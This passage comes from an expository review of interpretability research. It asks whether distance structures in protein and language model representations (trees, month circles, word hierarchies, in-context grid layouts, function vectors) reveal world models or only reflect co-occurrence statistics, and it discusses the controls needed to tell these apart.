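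Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, therefore compared the trees themselves. Protein language models learn to predict the amino acids in a protein's sequence. The researchers computed a vector for each protein, measured the straight-line distances between the vectors, and built a tree from them by neighbour joining, a standard method. They scored the tree with the normalised Robinson–Foulds distance, which counts the internal branches found in only one of two trees and divides by the largest possible number. The score is 0 when all internal branches match and 1 when none do. It would be 0.8 for the eight species above.

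The tests included 1,533 trees from published studies and 9,586 trees of gene families. None of the existing models, including Evo 2, beat Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because averages over a genome contain far more information about a species than one protein does, and getting the large groups right raises a correlation. But the tests make it harder to argue that models of this kind represent ancestry in general. Protein models may still encode evolutionary distance in a form that straight-line distances between their vectors don't capture.

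Ektefaie and colleagues then trained a model called PHYLA to arrange proteins by ancestry. It reads many sequences together and learns from groups of four. For proteins A, B, C and D, there are three ways to form two pairs, and each has a sum of distances:

$$D_{AB}+D_{CD}, \qquad D_{AC}+D_{BD}, \qquad D_{AD}+D_{BC}$$

Four proteins can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within its two pairs. In a tree, the split with the smallest sum shows which proteins belong together. In the example of eight species, if A and B are sisters and so are C and D within one group, pairing the sisters gives a sum of 2, and the other two splits each give 4. Training rewards PHYLA when the smallest sum of its own distances comes from the correct split.

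PHYLA has 24 million parameters, but it rebuilt the published trees 8% better than ESM3, which has 1.4 billion. It also did better than the other models at grouping bacterial sequences from class down to species. Distances between vectors can therefore represent ancestry fairly well if the model is trained to do this. The usual methods of evolutionary biology, which align the sequences first and then search for the best tree, were still more accurate.

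PHYLA's success does not remove the objection about similar sequences. Its training distances were essentially Hamming distances between aligned proteins, based on the share of positions that match. Training on distances from actual trees did not improve results significantly. PHYLA may have learned mainly to align sequences and count the differences, which is useful but not necessarily a model of how the proteins evolved.

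Ektefaie and colleagues also used PHYLA to build a tree of life and a tree of tuberculosis bacteria. Both differed from the accepted trees and grouped some organisms by known differences in function. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned true biological structure. But in the earlier tests, they had counted agreement with accepted trees as success. If agreement and disagreement can both count in a model's favour, comparing its trees with the accepted ones can't reveal a fault in the model.

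## Calendars, maps and word hierarchies in language models

It was unclear whether the distances between species in DNA models reflected ancestry or only the composition of the DNA. The same question applies to language models and text. The internal distances in language models match calendars, maps and taxonomies, which encouraged the idea that these systems contain world models. Research from 2026 traces much of this geometry to how often words appear near each other.

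### Circles, coordinates and right angles

Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the months of the year and the days of the week in circles. In a plot of a model's activations for the 12 month names along the directions in which they vary most (the principal components), January lies between December and February. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on activations for places and historical events, and could read off latitude, longitude and date. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works even with fairly few principal components. Reading off coordinates with a probe is a weaker result than a match between distance matrices, because a probe can pick out two useful directions and ignore the rest.

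Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, made a more exact prediction about categories. Adding a vector for "animal" to a model's final activation should make animal words more probable without changing the odds between a mammal and a bird. Adding a vector ℓ changes the log-odds between two words by ℓ·(g₁ − g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the words' output vectors. For two animal words the change must be zero, so all animal words have the same product with the "animal" vector. Park and colleagues prove that this vector must then be at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal":

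$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the vector from the parent to its child was close to 0, as predicted, and LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results. The right angles appeared with the causal inner product but not with the ordinary one. The cosines between categories also resembled a table of WordNet distances, though they compared the two by eye and did not compute a score for the whole matrix.

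They also added the step from "plant" to "animal" to the final activation. On average, the log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1, while the log-odds between mammal and reptile words changed by only −0.06. The change for individual mammal–reptile pairs had a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to change the odds more than threefold, so the two levels of the hierarchy were independent only on average. These figures follow directly from the output vectors, whatever the text, so they measure the same geometry again and do not provide separate evidence about how the model works.

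All these results concern the output layer and words that the model stores as a single unit. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies the same question in intermediate layers and for longer names, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players.

### How word counts produce a circle

A word embedding model such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector. Earlier work had shown that these vectors come, to a good approximation, from a table of co-occurrence:

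$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

Here P with two subscripts is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P with one subscript is a word's frequency. The entry is 0 if two words co-occur as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they co-occur three times that often. Training finds vectors whose inner products reproduce this table as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

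Karkada and colleagues prove that if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, the months lie on circles. The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose the name of a season appears near itself three times as often as chance predicts, near the next or previous season 1.5 times as often, and near the opposite season exactly as often. For spring, summer, autumn and winter, the table is

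$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0\\ 0 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0 & 0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each coordinate of the word vectors comes from an eigenvector of this table M, meaning a list of numbers that multiplying by M only rescales. For example, multiplying M by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1, 0, −1, 0) again, so the eigenvalue is 1. Scaling each eigenvector to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates.

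| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

The coordinate of 0.67 is the same for every season, so subtracting the average removes it. The two coordinates with eigenvalue 1 put the seasons on a circle of radius 0.71, in calendar order. The coordinate of ±0.22 raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle. Earlier studies found this saddle shape for months in language models.

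For n equally spaced words, let c with subscript d be the table entry for words d places apart. The eigenvectors are waves that go round the calendar k times, with eigenvalues

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{n-1} c_d \cos\frac{2\pi k d}{n}$$

and each pair of waves places word j at the point

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k j}{n}\right)$$

The symmetry produces circles of some kind, but doesn't ensure that the once-a-year wave is the largest. That wave is the largest when co-occurrence falls smoothly as the interval grows. In Wikipedia, the fall was close to exponential for both months and years.

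A consistency test on the four seasons would give a perfect whole-matrix score of 1 if the expected matrix counts steps round the calendar, although the vectors contain only word counts. The inner products of the full vectors are the entries of M, so neighbouring seasons have a cosine distance of 0.6 and opposite seasons a distance of 1.

### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues computed word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve, as the theory predicts for a sequence with two ends. They found similar shapes inside the language model Gemma 2 2B, using short prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month.

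For maps, Karkada and colleagues calculated what would happen if the co-occurrence of two US states depended only on the distance between them. The main coordinates should then be slow waves across the country, dividing it into broad regions. The word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma all showed such patterns. This evidence is less exact than the evidence for months, because the researchers chose the two parameters by eye. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern for the states, which mostly separated names such as "West Virginia" from single-word names.

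Slow waves also explain why a linear probe can recover coordinates. A probe for latitude needs a quantity that increases steadily from south to north, and a sum of waves can approximate one. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probe's squared error for evenly spaced words. When the probe uses r principal components, the limit falls roughly as 1/r on a line and as 1/√r on a map. The error of a probe for the years 1900 to 2020 fell at the predicted rate.

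Irregularities in the text distort the geometry of months and years. "May" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components of the word embeddings. When the prompt was "May" alone, Gemma's representation of it also lay off the circle in every layer, but this distortion faded when the prompt made clear that it was a month. The curve of years in the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them.

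### Erasing the links between months

To test whether the circle depends on phrases like "from March to April", Karkada and colleagues set the table entry for every pair of months to 0 and recomputed the embeddings. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but deleting those sentences would also have changed the counts between those months and the other words in the sentences.

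The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products were close to the entries that had been erased. The experiment used word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, so it does not show whether a language model trained without those sentences would behave the same way.

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects many words. "Ski" is more common in winter contexts and "beach" in summer ones. Suppose word i is most common at time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

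$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where g is a wave with an average of zero. If the time of year is the only link between words, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year. For example, if g is a cosine wave of height 0.5, K is a cosine wave of height 0.125. Two words from the same time of year then co-occur 12.5% more often than chance predicts, and two words half a year apart 12.5% less often.

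December and January therefore have similar links to "ski", "beach" and every other seasonal word, even if the entry for the pair is blank. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the table has 625 million entries, and the erased block contains 144 of them. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions can't reproduce every entry, so it keeps the patterns that many words share.

As a check, the researchers built embeddings from only the 12 months and ten seasonal words, again without the links between months, and recovered the order of the months. They did not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". They had ranked how seasonal each word was by how closely its links to the months followed a yearly wave, so the selection already used the calendar. But adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

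### Chords and stars

The same reasoning applies to symmetries other than a shift round the calendar. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) consider any group of rearrangements of the words that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. They prove that the symmetry determines which shapes the embeddings can form, while the co-occurrence counts determine the size of each shape.

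Their new example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The two symmetries are transposition, which moves every chord up by the same interval, and inversion, which turns the scale upside down and swaps major with minor. If both held exactly, the 300 separate entries of the table would reduce to 19 values. Those 19 values explained 82% of the variation in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

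The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the real ones, but both sets of positions came from the same chorales, so the match mostly confirms that the counts are nearly symmetric. The pattern also appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91. For ChordBERT, Storan and colleagues chose a layer that showed the pattern well and based the prediction on the model's own similarities.

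The order of the chords shows that an expected matrix can itself be wrong. On the circle, moving up one semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. Moving up a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. C is therefore next to G and far from C sharp, an arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths. An expected matrix that counted semitones would show large mismatches, although the embeddings correctly reflect how Bach used the chords. The symmetry also allows a circle of semitones, so the order by fifths comes only from the counts.

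Storan and colleagues also reanalysed a finding by Berdnikov and Liokumovich, who prompted language models about the positions of 188 stars and constellations and found them arranged on a sphere. In Mistral Large 2, the arrangement had an average cosine of 0.92 with the real sky, compared with 0.12 after shuffling. The theory also predicts finer patterns beyond the sphere, and these appeared in the expected order in five of the seven models.

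By contrast, in 17 million words of Wikipedia, where many of these names have other meanings, how often the names occurred together was unrelated to their separation in the sky (correlation 0.01). Storan and colleagues then searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four whose co-occurrence table correlated significantly with the sky. Embeddings from those four had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the real positions, compared with 0.22 after shuffling.

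The four books are weaker evidence than the cosine suggests, because the researchers chose them for agreeing with the sky. About one book in 24 would pass such a test by chance. The researchers estimate from simulations that matching the model's accuracy would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind. A large model's training data could easily include that much, but it may also include tables of coordinates, which give positions directly.

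### Random categories and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues raised a different objection to the right angles between levels of a hierarchy. They argued that these angles appear for almost any set of words, even random ones or opposites such as joy and sadness. They ran the original study's code on six categories of emotion, such as joy, anger and disgust, and on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. ChatGPT supplied both sets, and a companion post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, lists the words.

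Park and colleagues had also found that mammals, birds and fish cluster at the corners of a triangle, and that more categories form shapes with more corners. The random nonsense categories produced the same pattern, and so did animal categories when random numbers replaced the trained word vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others, so nearly every category becomes a corner.

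High dimension also explains the near-right angles. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, this is 0.022, so the cosine is almost always between −0.07 and 0.07. The causal inner product adds to the effect. If a model had at least as many dimensions as vocabulary items, this inner product could make every pair of items exactly perpendicular. Gemma has about 256,000 vocabulary items, so the inner product can only approximate this.

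Park, the hierarchy study's first author, replied online that the original experiments did lack sufficient baselines, but he disputed the plot of joy and sadness, which used no estimate of the vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22. This is ten times the standard deviation for random directions, so the two vectors are neither perpendicular nor opposite. A positive value makes sense if both share a component for emotion in general.

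The revised study added three controls. The simplest replaces each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine between the parent and the step to the child is then far from 0. Park takes this as evidence that high dimension doesn't explain the right angles. But high dimension itself predicts a value far from 0 here. If the child c and the false parent p are perpendicular and equally long, then

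$$\cos(c - p,\ p) = \frac{c\cdot p - \lVert p\rVert^2}{\lVert c - p\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx -0.71$$

The control shows that a true parent and child have something in common, but what they share could be meaning or only words, since every word on the list for mammals is also on the list for animals.

A second control therefore keeps the word lists but shuffles the vectors among the words, and the right angles remain. Park and colleagues explain why using a child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" and a parent category that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". If the six word vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the parent's average has a squared length of 1/6. The inner product of the two averages is also 1/6, so the difference between them is exactly perpendicular to the parent's average. Any nested lists of such vectors would give this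 result, whatever the words meant.

The third control estimates each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so the parent's sample no longer contains all of the child's words. The cosine stayed near 0 with the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 with shuffled ones. This drop is expected for meaningless lists, since the cosine would be about −0.24 if the child had half its parent's words and all word vectors were perpendicular. Real categories don't show the drop because their words have a common component, so different samples of animal words give nearly the same average. This is good evidence that the output vectors reflect the categories, and the critics' plots did not include such a test.

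### A taxonomy from word counts

The common component could itself come from word counts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words co-occur more often when they are closer together in WordNet. They fitted the average table entry at d steps with

$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

If every entry followed such a curve exactly, the main coordinates would divide the tree into broad groups first, then finer ones. Suppose organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. With the fitted curve, the coordinate that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of 2.7, and the one that separates birds from fish has an eigenvalue of 1.8, so the broad division accounts for more of the distances.

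Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of small trees from WordNet and compared the predicted coordinates with those of word2vec and Gemma 2B. Both models matched the prediction much better than shuffled words did. They then repeated the right-angle test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve, and the cosines were again close to but not exactly 0. The right angles are therefore compatible with a model that has no special mechanism for hierarchies.

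Their theory covers the average co-occurrence at each distance but not the scatter around it. Word counts can therefore explain the broad shape of the hierarchy, but the theory doesn't predict which individual pairs will deviate from that shape. The test also excluded words with several meanings, and the comparison with Gemma again covers only its output vectors.

### Text statistics and the world

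These results support two readings. On the sceptical reading, text statistics alone are enough to produce a match with a calendar or taxonomy. Word2vec can't answer a question or follow an argument, yet it passes the same tests as a language model, so passing them can't be evidence of anything beyond those statistics. Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because it is useful.

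The other reading is that a model learns about the world through text statistics. People write about skiing in December because of the seasons, and about nearby states together because they are neighbours. The experiment with the erased months supports this reading, since the circle didn't depend on statements about the order of months. The embeddings recovered it from the seasons' effect on thousands of words, which is the kind of indirect evidence scientists use to discover hidden variables.

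Both readings can be true, because one is about what is needed to produce the match and the other is about why the text contains the pattern. The sceptical reading is stronger for a consistency test, because the test is supposed to distinguish a sound world model from a flawed one, and it can't do that if word counts alone can get a perfect score. Knowing the order of the months from the words that appear near their names is real knowledge, but it is much less than being able to work out which month comes five months after November.

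Comparing a model's arrangement of years with the true calendar can reveal distortions inherited from its training text, such as the crowding of years around a war. These distortions are still errors, even though they come from text statistics.

### What a control must include

A match between a language model and a known structure should count as evidence of a world model only if it exceeds what the method, the dimension and the text would produce without one. Researchers can rule out the method and the dimension by repeating the analysis with untrained vectors and with random categories that have the same sizes and overlaps as the real ones. The result for the random categories is the baseline, which need not be 0, as the −0.71 for the false parents shows. Each concept vector should also come from its own sample of words, so that nested word lists can't create the relation.

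The control for text should be a full set of word embeddings computed from text like the model's training data. Raw counts for the pairs under test aren't enough, because the embeddings recovered the distances between months from other words. The researcher can hold the embedding distances constant in a partial correlation and check whether any agreement with the expected matrix remains. In the four seasons example, no agreement would remain.

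The choice of text also affects how well word statistics seem to explain the star positions. Someone who checked only Wikipedia would have concluded that they couldn't. Choosing books because they match the sky makes the statistical explanation look better than it is. Researchers should choose texts by subject before computing any distances from them.

The most useful pairs of places are those whose distance apart doesn't match how often texts mention them together. For example, two distant financial centres may appear together in the news far more often than two neighbouring villages. If the distances between a model's representations of such places match the map, while the distances between their word embeddings reflect how often they are mentioned together, the model has learned something about geography that simple co-occurrence doesn't supply.

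## Whether models use the relations found in them

A language model might represent the positions of cities more accurately than word counts alone would allow, yet not use those positions to answer a question about travel. A distance matrix can't show whether a relation affects the output. Researchers test this with interventions, or with tasks that a model can do well only by using the relation.

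### Layouts learned from a prompt

Some relations exist only in a prompt, so unlike the order of the months, they can't come from word counts in the training data. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt was a random walk on the grid, a long list in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The language model Llama 3.1 8B had to continue the list, and any neighbour of the last word was correct.

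As the walk grew longer, the model's activations for the words came to match the grid. In another experiment, the words lay on a ring, with "apple" opposite "orange". The two were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite each other by layer 26. The researchers measured the fit with the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where h is a word's average activation vector, and A is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It reached its lowest value shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggests that the layout helps with prediction but doesn't prove it.

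The researchers also put the days of the week on a ring in the wrong order. The ordinary week still dominated the activations, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth principal components. But with a long enough prompt, the model's predictions followed the new ring. A consistency test could easily miss the new ring. Suppose it links each day to the one two days later, and the old ring is twice as wide in the activations. The whole-matrix score is then 1 for the ordinary week and −0.5 for the ring the model follows.

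In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a layout later. They call a representation inert if it is present but plays no causal role in the response. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. To check that a model had learned the layout, they correlated the distances between the words' activations with the number of steps between the words. This check is close to a consistency test. They then used the prompt length at which the correlation was highest.

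In one version of the task, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, for the model to continue. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting markers separated it from the answer. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the first version but struggled in the second, even though the layout was at least as clear in their activations. Longer prompts didn't help. Models can therefore behave differently in the two versions even when the distances are similar. The delay before the answer may not be the only cause, since the second version also requires the model to follow an instruction.

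In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it. The models had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, they were right about 40% of the time for rules of one or two steps, which is little better than guessing. For the one-step rule, naming a random neighbour seen in the walk would be right 33% of the time. The two-step rule pairs the eight words in the top half of the grid with the eight in the bottom half, and the prompt showed six of these pairs. That left three possible answers for the new word, so picking one at random would also be right 33% of the time.

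Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule itself. However, the words' activations matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. The layout was partly missing where the model needed it, so "inert" may be the wrong description of this failure. Distances computed from one part of a prompt may not hold in another.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four 2025 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 generally did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models may do much better.

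The link between geometry and success also depends on the task. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how straight the path of Gemma 2 27B's activations is from one word to the next. On grid walks, the model preferred valid neighbours more strongly when the path was straighter (correlation 0.87). This figure comes from averages at only five prompt lengths, and both quantities rose with length. When the prompt instead gave example questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals, changes in straightness didn't correlate with success.

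### Function vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the parts of a model that represent a relation consistently with the parts that produce the answer. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between words in a transformer. Each prompt gave examples of one of seven relations, such as opposites or plurals, and the model had to complete another example. Each relation appeared in three formats: English questions, questions in another language, and multiple choice.

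They used RSA on each head separately to find heads that represent the relation regardless of format. The expected similarity matrix had a 1 for each pair of prompts about the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. They then ranked the heads by their whole-matrix scores.

To find heads that produce the answer, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. A clean prompt might be "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". The corrupted version, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", no longer shows a consistent relation. The researchers ran the corrupted prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from clean runs, and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, y:

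$$\text{effect} = P(y \mid \text{corrupted, head replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{corrupted})$$

The table shows how many heads the two rankings share. The last column is the number expected if the rankings were unrelated, given each model's total number of heads.

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
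| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The heads with the largest effect on the answer are therefore mostly different from those that represent the relation most consistently. But the top 100 heads by each measure overlap at least about three times as much as chance predicts.

A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads with the largest patching effects. The function vectors for one relation were nearly perpendicular across question types, so a consistency test on them would fail. But copying one head's output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted English questions still raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23. Two vectors can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still help the model do the same task.

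The researchers also added up the outputs of the top RSA heads. They call the sum a Concept Vector, but that term usually has a broader meaning, so "RSA vector" is clearer here. They tested both kinds of vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations. The prompts mixed a relation such as opposites with translation into French. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally preferred the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which output gained the most probability, in percentage points, when they added a vector for opposites.

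| Format the vector came from | Function vector | RSA vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French questions | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector encoded the format as well as the relation, while the RSA vector had nearly the same effect regardless of its source. This example is favourable because the researchers tuned the steering strength on opposites. Across relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and RSA vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

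The steering results show that later layers can respond to the relation in the RSA heads. They don't show that the model normally relies on it, because the researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15. RSA vectors also had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but can't introduce one.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the RSA heads may be a backup, which would explain why patching doesn't find them. But if the heads could do the task alone, adding their output to a prompt without examples should have helped. They may instead work only in combination with other heads, which patching one head at a time would miss.

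### Evolutionary distance in a protein model

MSA Pairformer is a protein model that predicts which parts of a folded protein touch. It takes the protein and a set of related sequences as input, and each of its 22 layers gives every related sequence a weight. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it* (2026) compared these weights with evolutionary trees for 5,413 protein families. Together, the weights typically explained about three-quarters of the variation in the sequences' evolutionary distance from the protein. As with Evo 2's tree of life, the developers had not trained the model to predict this distance.

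The weights are part of the model's calculation, so the researchers could test how much they matter by making them all equal. The learned weights raised the precision of the predicted contacts by only about 0.008 on average. On CASP15, a standard set of proteins held out from training, precision was 0.553 with the learned weights and 0.552 with equal ones. The model's developers had reported a larger gain, from 0.50 to 0.52. Arcadia Science suggests the developers may have measured the lower figure before the last stage of training.

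If the model benefited from evolutionary distance, the learned weights should help most in families where they match the tree best. The researchers found no clear trend like this, so a family's score on a consistency test would not have predicted whether the weights were useful.

The average gain was small, but individual effects were large in both directions. For one protein, the learned weights raised precision from 0.35 to 0.71, while for another they reduced it from 0.52 to 0.48. The researchers shuffled the weights among the relatives in the 25 families with the largest gains and the 25 with the largest losses. Shuffling from the early layers onward largely eliminated both the gains and the losses. The same middle layers mattered most in both groups. The model therefore uses the weights even when they reduce precision.

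Making the weights equal removes only one source of information about evolution. The related sequences are still in the input, so other parts of the model could identify close relatives. The experiment shows that these weights are seldom important for predicting contacts, but not that the model can predict them without any information about evolutionary distance.

### Training the geometry directly

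*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that a relation can improve a model's answers. The task used four nonsense words, including "baf" and "zir", each with a correct response of "left" or "right". From time to time, all four correct responses reversed without warning. After one mistake, a participant who understands the task can switch the answers for the other three words without relearning each one. The researchers classed a session as showing inference if the answer to the next new word after a reversal was right significantly more often than chance.

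They then measured how the models represented the hidden context, meaning which of the two sets of answers was in force. One measure is cross-condition generalisation, for which they trained a linear classifier to identify the context on two of the words and tested it on the other two. The other is the parallelism score. Let x be the average activation vector for a word in a given context. The score is the average, over pairs of words s and t, of

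$$\cos\big(x_{s,2}-x_{s,1},\ x_{t,2}-x_{t,1}\big)$$

It is 1 if changing the context moves every word's vector in the same direction, and around 0 if the directions are unrelated.

A table of ordinary straight-line distances contains enough information to calculate this score. For any four vectors,

$$(b-a)\cdot(d-c) = \tfrac12\big(\lVert a-d\rVert^2+\lVert b-c\rVert^2-\lVert a-c\rVert^2-\lVert b-d\rVert^2\big)$$

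But a whole-matrix score compares pairs one at a time, so it doesn't test whether these differences are parallel.

The classifier's accuracy on the other words was 0.85 in sessions with inference and 0.75 in sessions without it. The parallelism scores were 0.50 and 0.41, respectively. Models represented the identity of the words almost perfectly in both kinds of session, so the difference was specific to the context. Model size may explain part of this difference, because larger models showed inference more often and tended to represent the context more clearly.

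Two training experiments provide causal evidence. In one, Zeng and Wang trained models to predict the text of other sessions. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the parallelism score rose from 0.48 to 0.64. The geometry and the behaviour improved together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other.

In the other experiment, the training rewarded only the geometry. It made the differences between contexts more parallel, and did the same for responses and outcomes, without asking the model to predict any text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the next new word after a switch rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The accuracy is a better guide to the size of the effect because the definition of inference is strict. In a session with 12 switches, for example, a model needs at least ten correct answers to qualify.

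The effect depended on which layers they trained:

| Layers trained | Gain in accuracy on the next new word | p |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.048 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.166 | 0.005 |
| Higher | 0.206 | 0.005 |
| All | 0.178 | 0.005 |

The gains appeared where the parallel arrangement had become stronger, which supports a causal role for it. But the training used labels for the context, response and outcome of each example to compare them. The models may have improved because they learned to recognise the context, not because the differences became parallel. Training with the same labels towards a different arrangement would distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also shows how the geometry can affect models after this training, and the original models may have relied on it much less.

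### Behavioural tests of a world model

A researcher can also test for a world model without looking at activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied networks trained on directions for taxi routes in New York. If two routes end at the same intersection, the same continuations should be possible after both, and their compression test checks whether the network accepts the same ones. Their distinction tests check whether the network separates routes that end at different intersections.

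One network, trained on random routes, scored 100% for compression when the test looked only one turn ahead, but 50% when the test included the longer continuations needed to tell intersections apart. The network had learned which turns were possible next but often treated two routes to the same place as leading to different places. Such networks did worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

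A distance matrix can easily hide inconsistencies in how a network handles different routes to the same intersection. A researcher would normally compute an intersection's concept vector by averaging the activations over many routes that end there. The distances between these averages could match the street map perfectly even if the activations, and the directions the network gives next, differed greatly from route to route.

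Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network assumes when it learns something new. Their inductive-bias probe starts from a list of possible states, such as the positions of the pieces in the board game Othello. It has four steps:

1. Assign a 0 or a 1 to each state at random.
2. Train a copy of the network on a few inputs labelled this way.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
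4. Repeat with new random labels.

A network that generalises from the state should give the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, whatever the labels were. It should often give different predictions for inputs in different states. The probe has a separate score for each of these properties, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

A transformer trained on Othello moves usually chose a legal move, but scored only 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same network without this training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training also lowered the second score in the four other kinds of network, though it raised the first. One explanation is that the networks had learned to group different boards that allow the same legal moves. When trained to draw the board, some networks drew it incorrectly but still got the set of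 legal moves right.

They also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none of them Newton's law of gravity. When they used a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, they found Newton's law every time.

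Probes and distance matrices show which information is present in the activations, while the inductive-bias probe shows which of that information shapes the network's predictions on a new task. Its result also depends only on whether two inputs share a state, not on how the researcher describes that state. By contrast, ordinary probes for Othello gave different results depending on whether researchers labelled pieces as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's.

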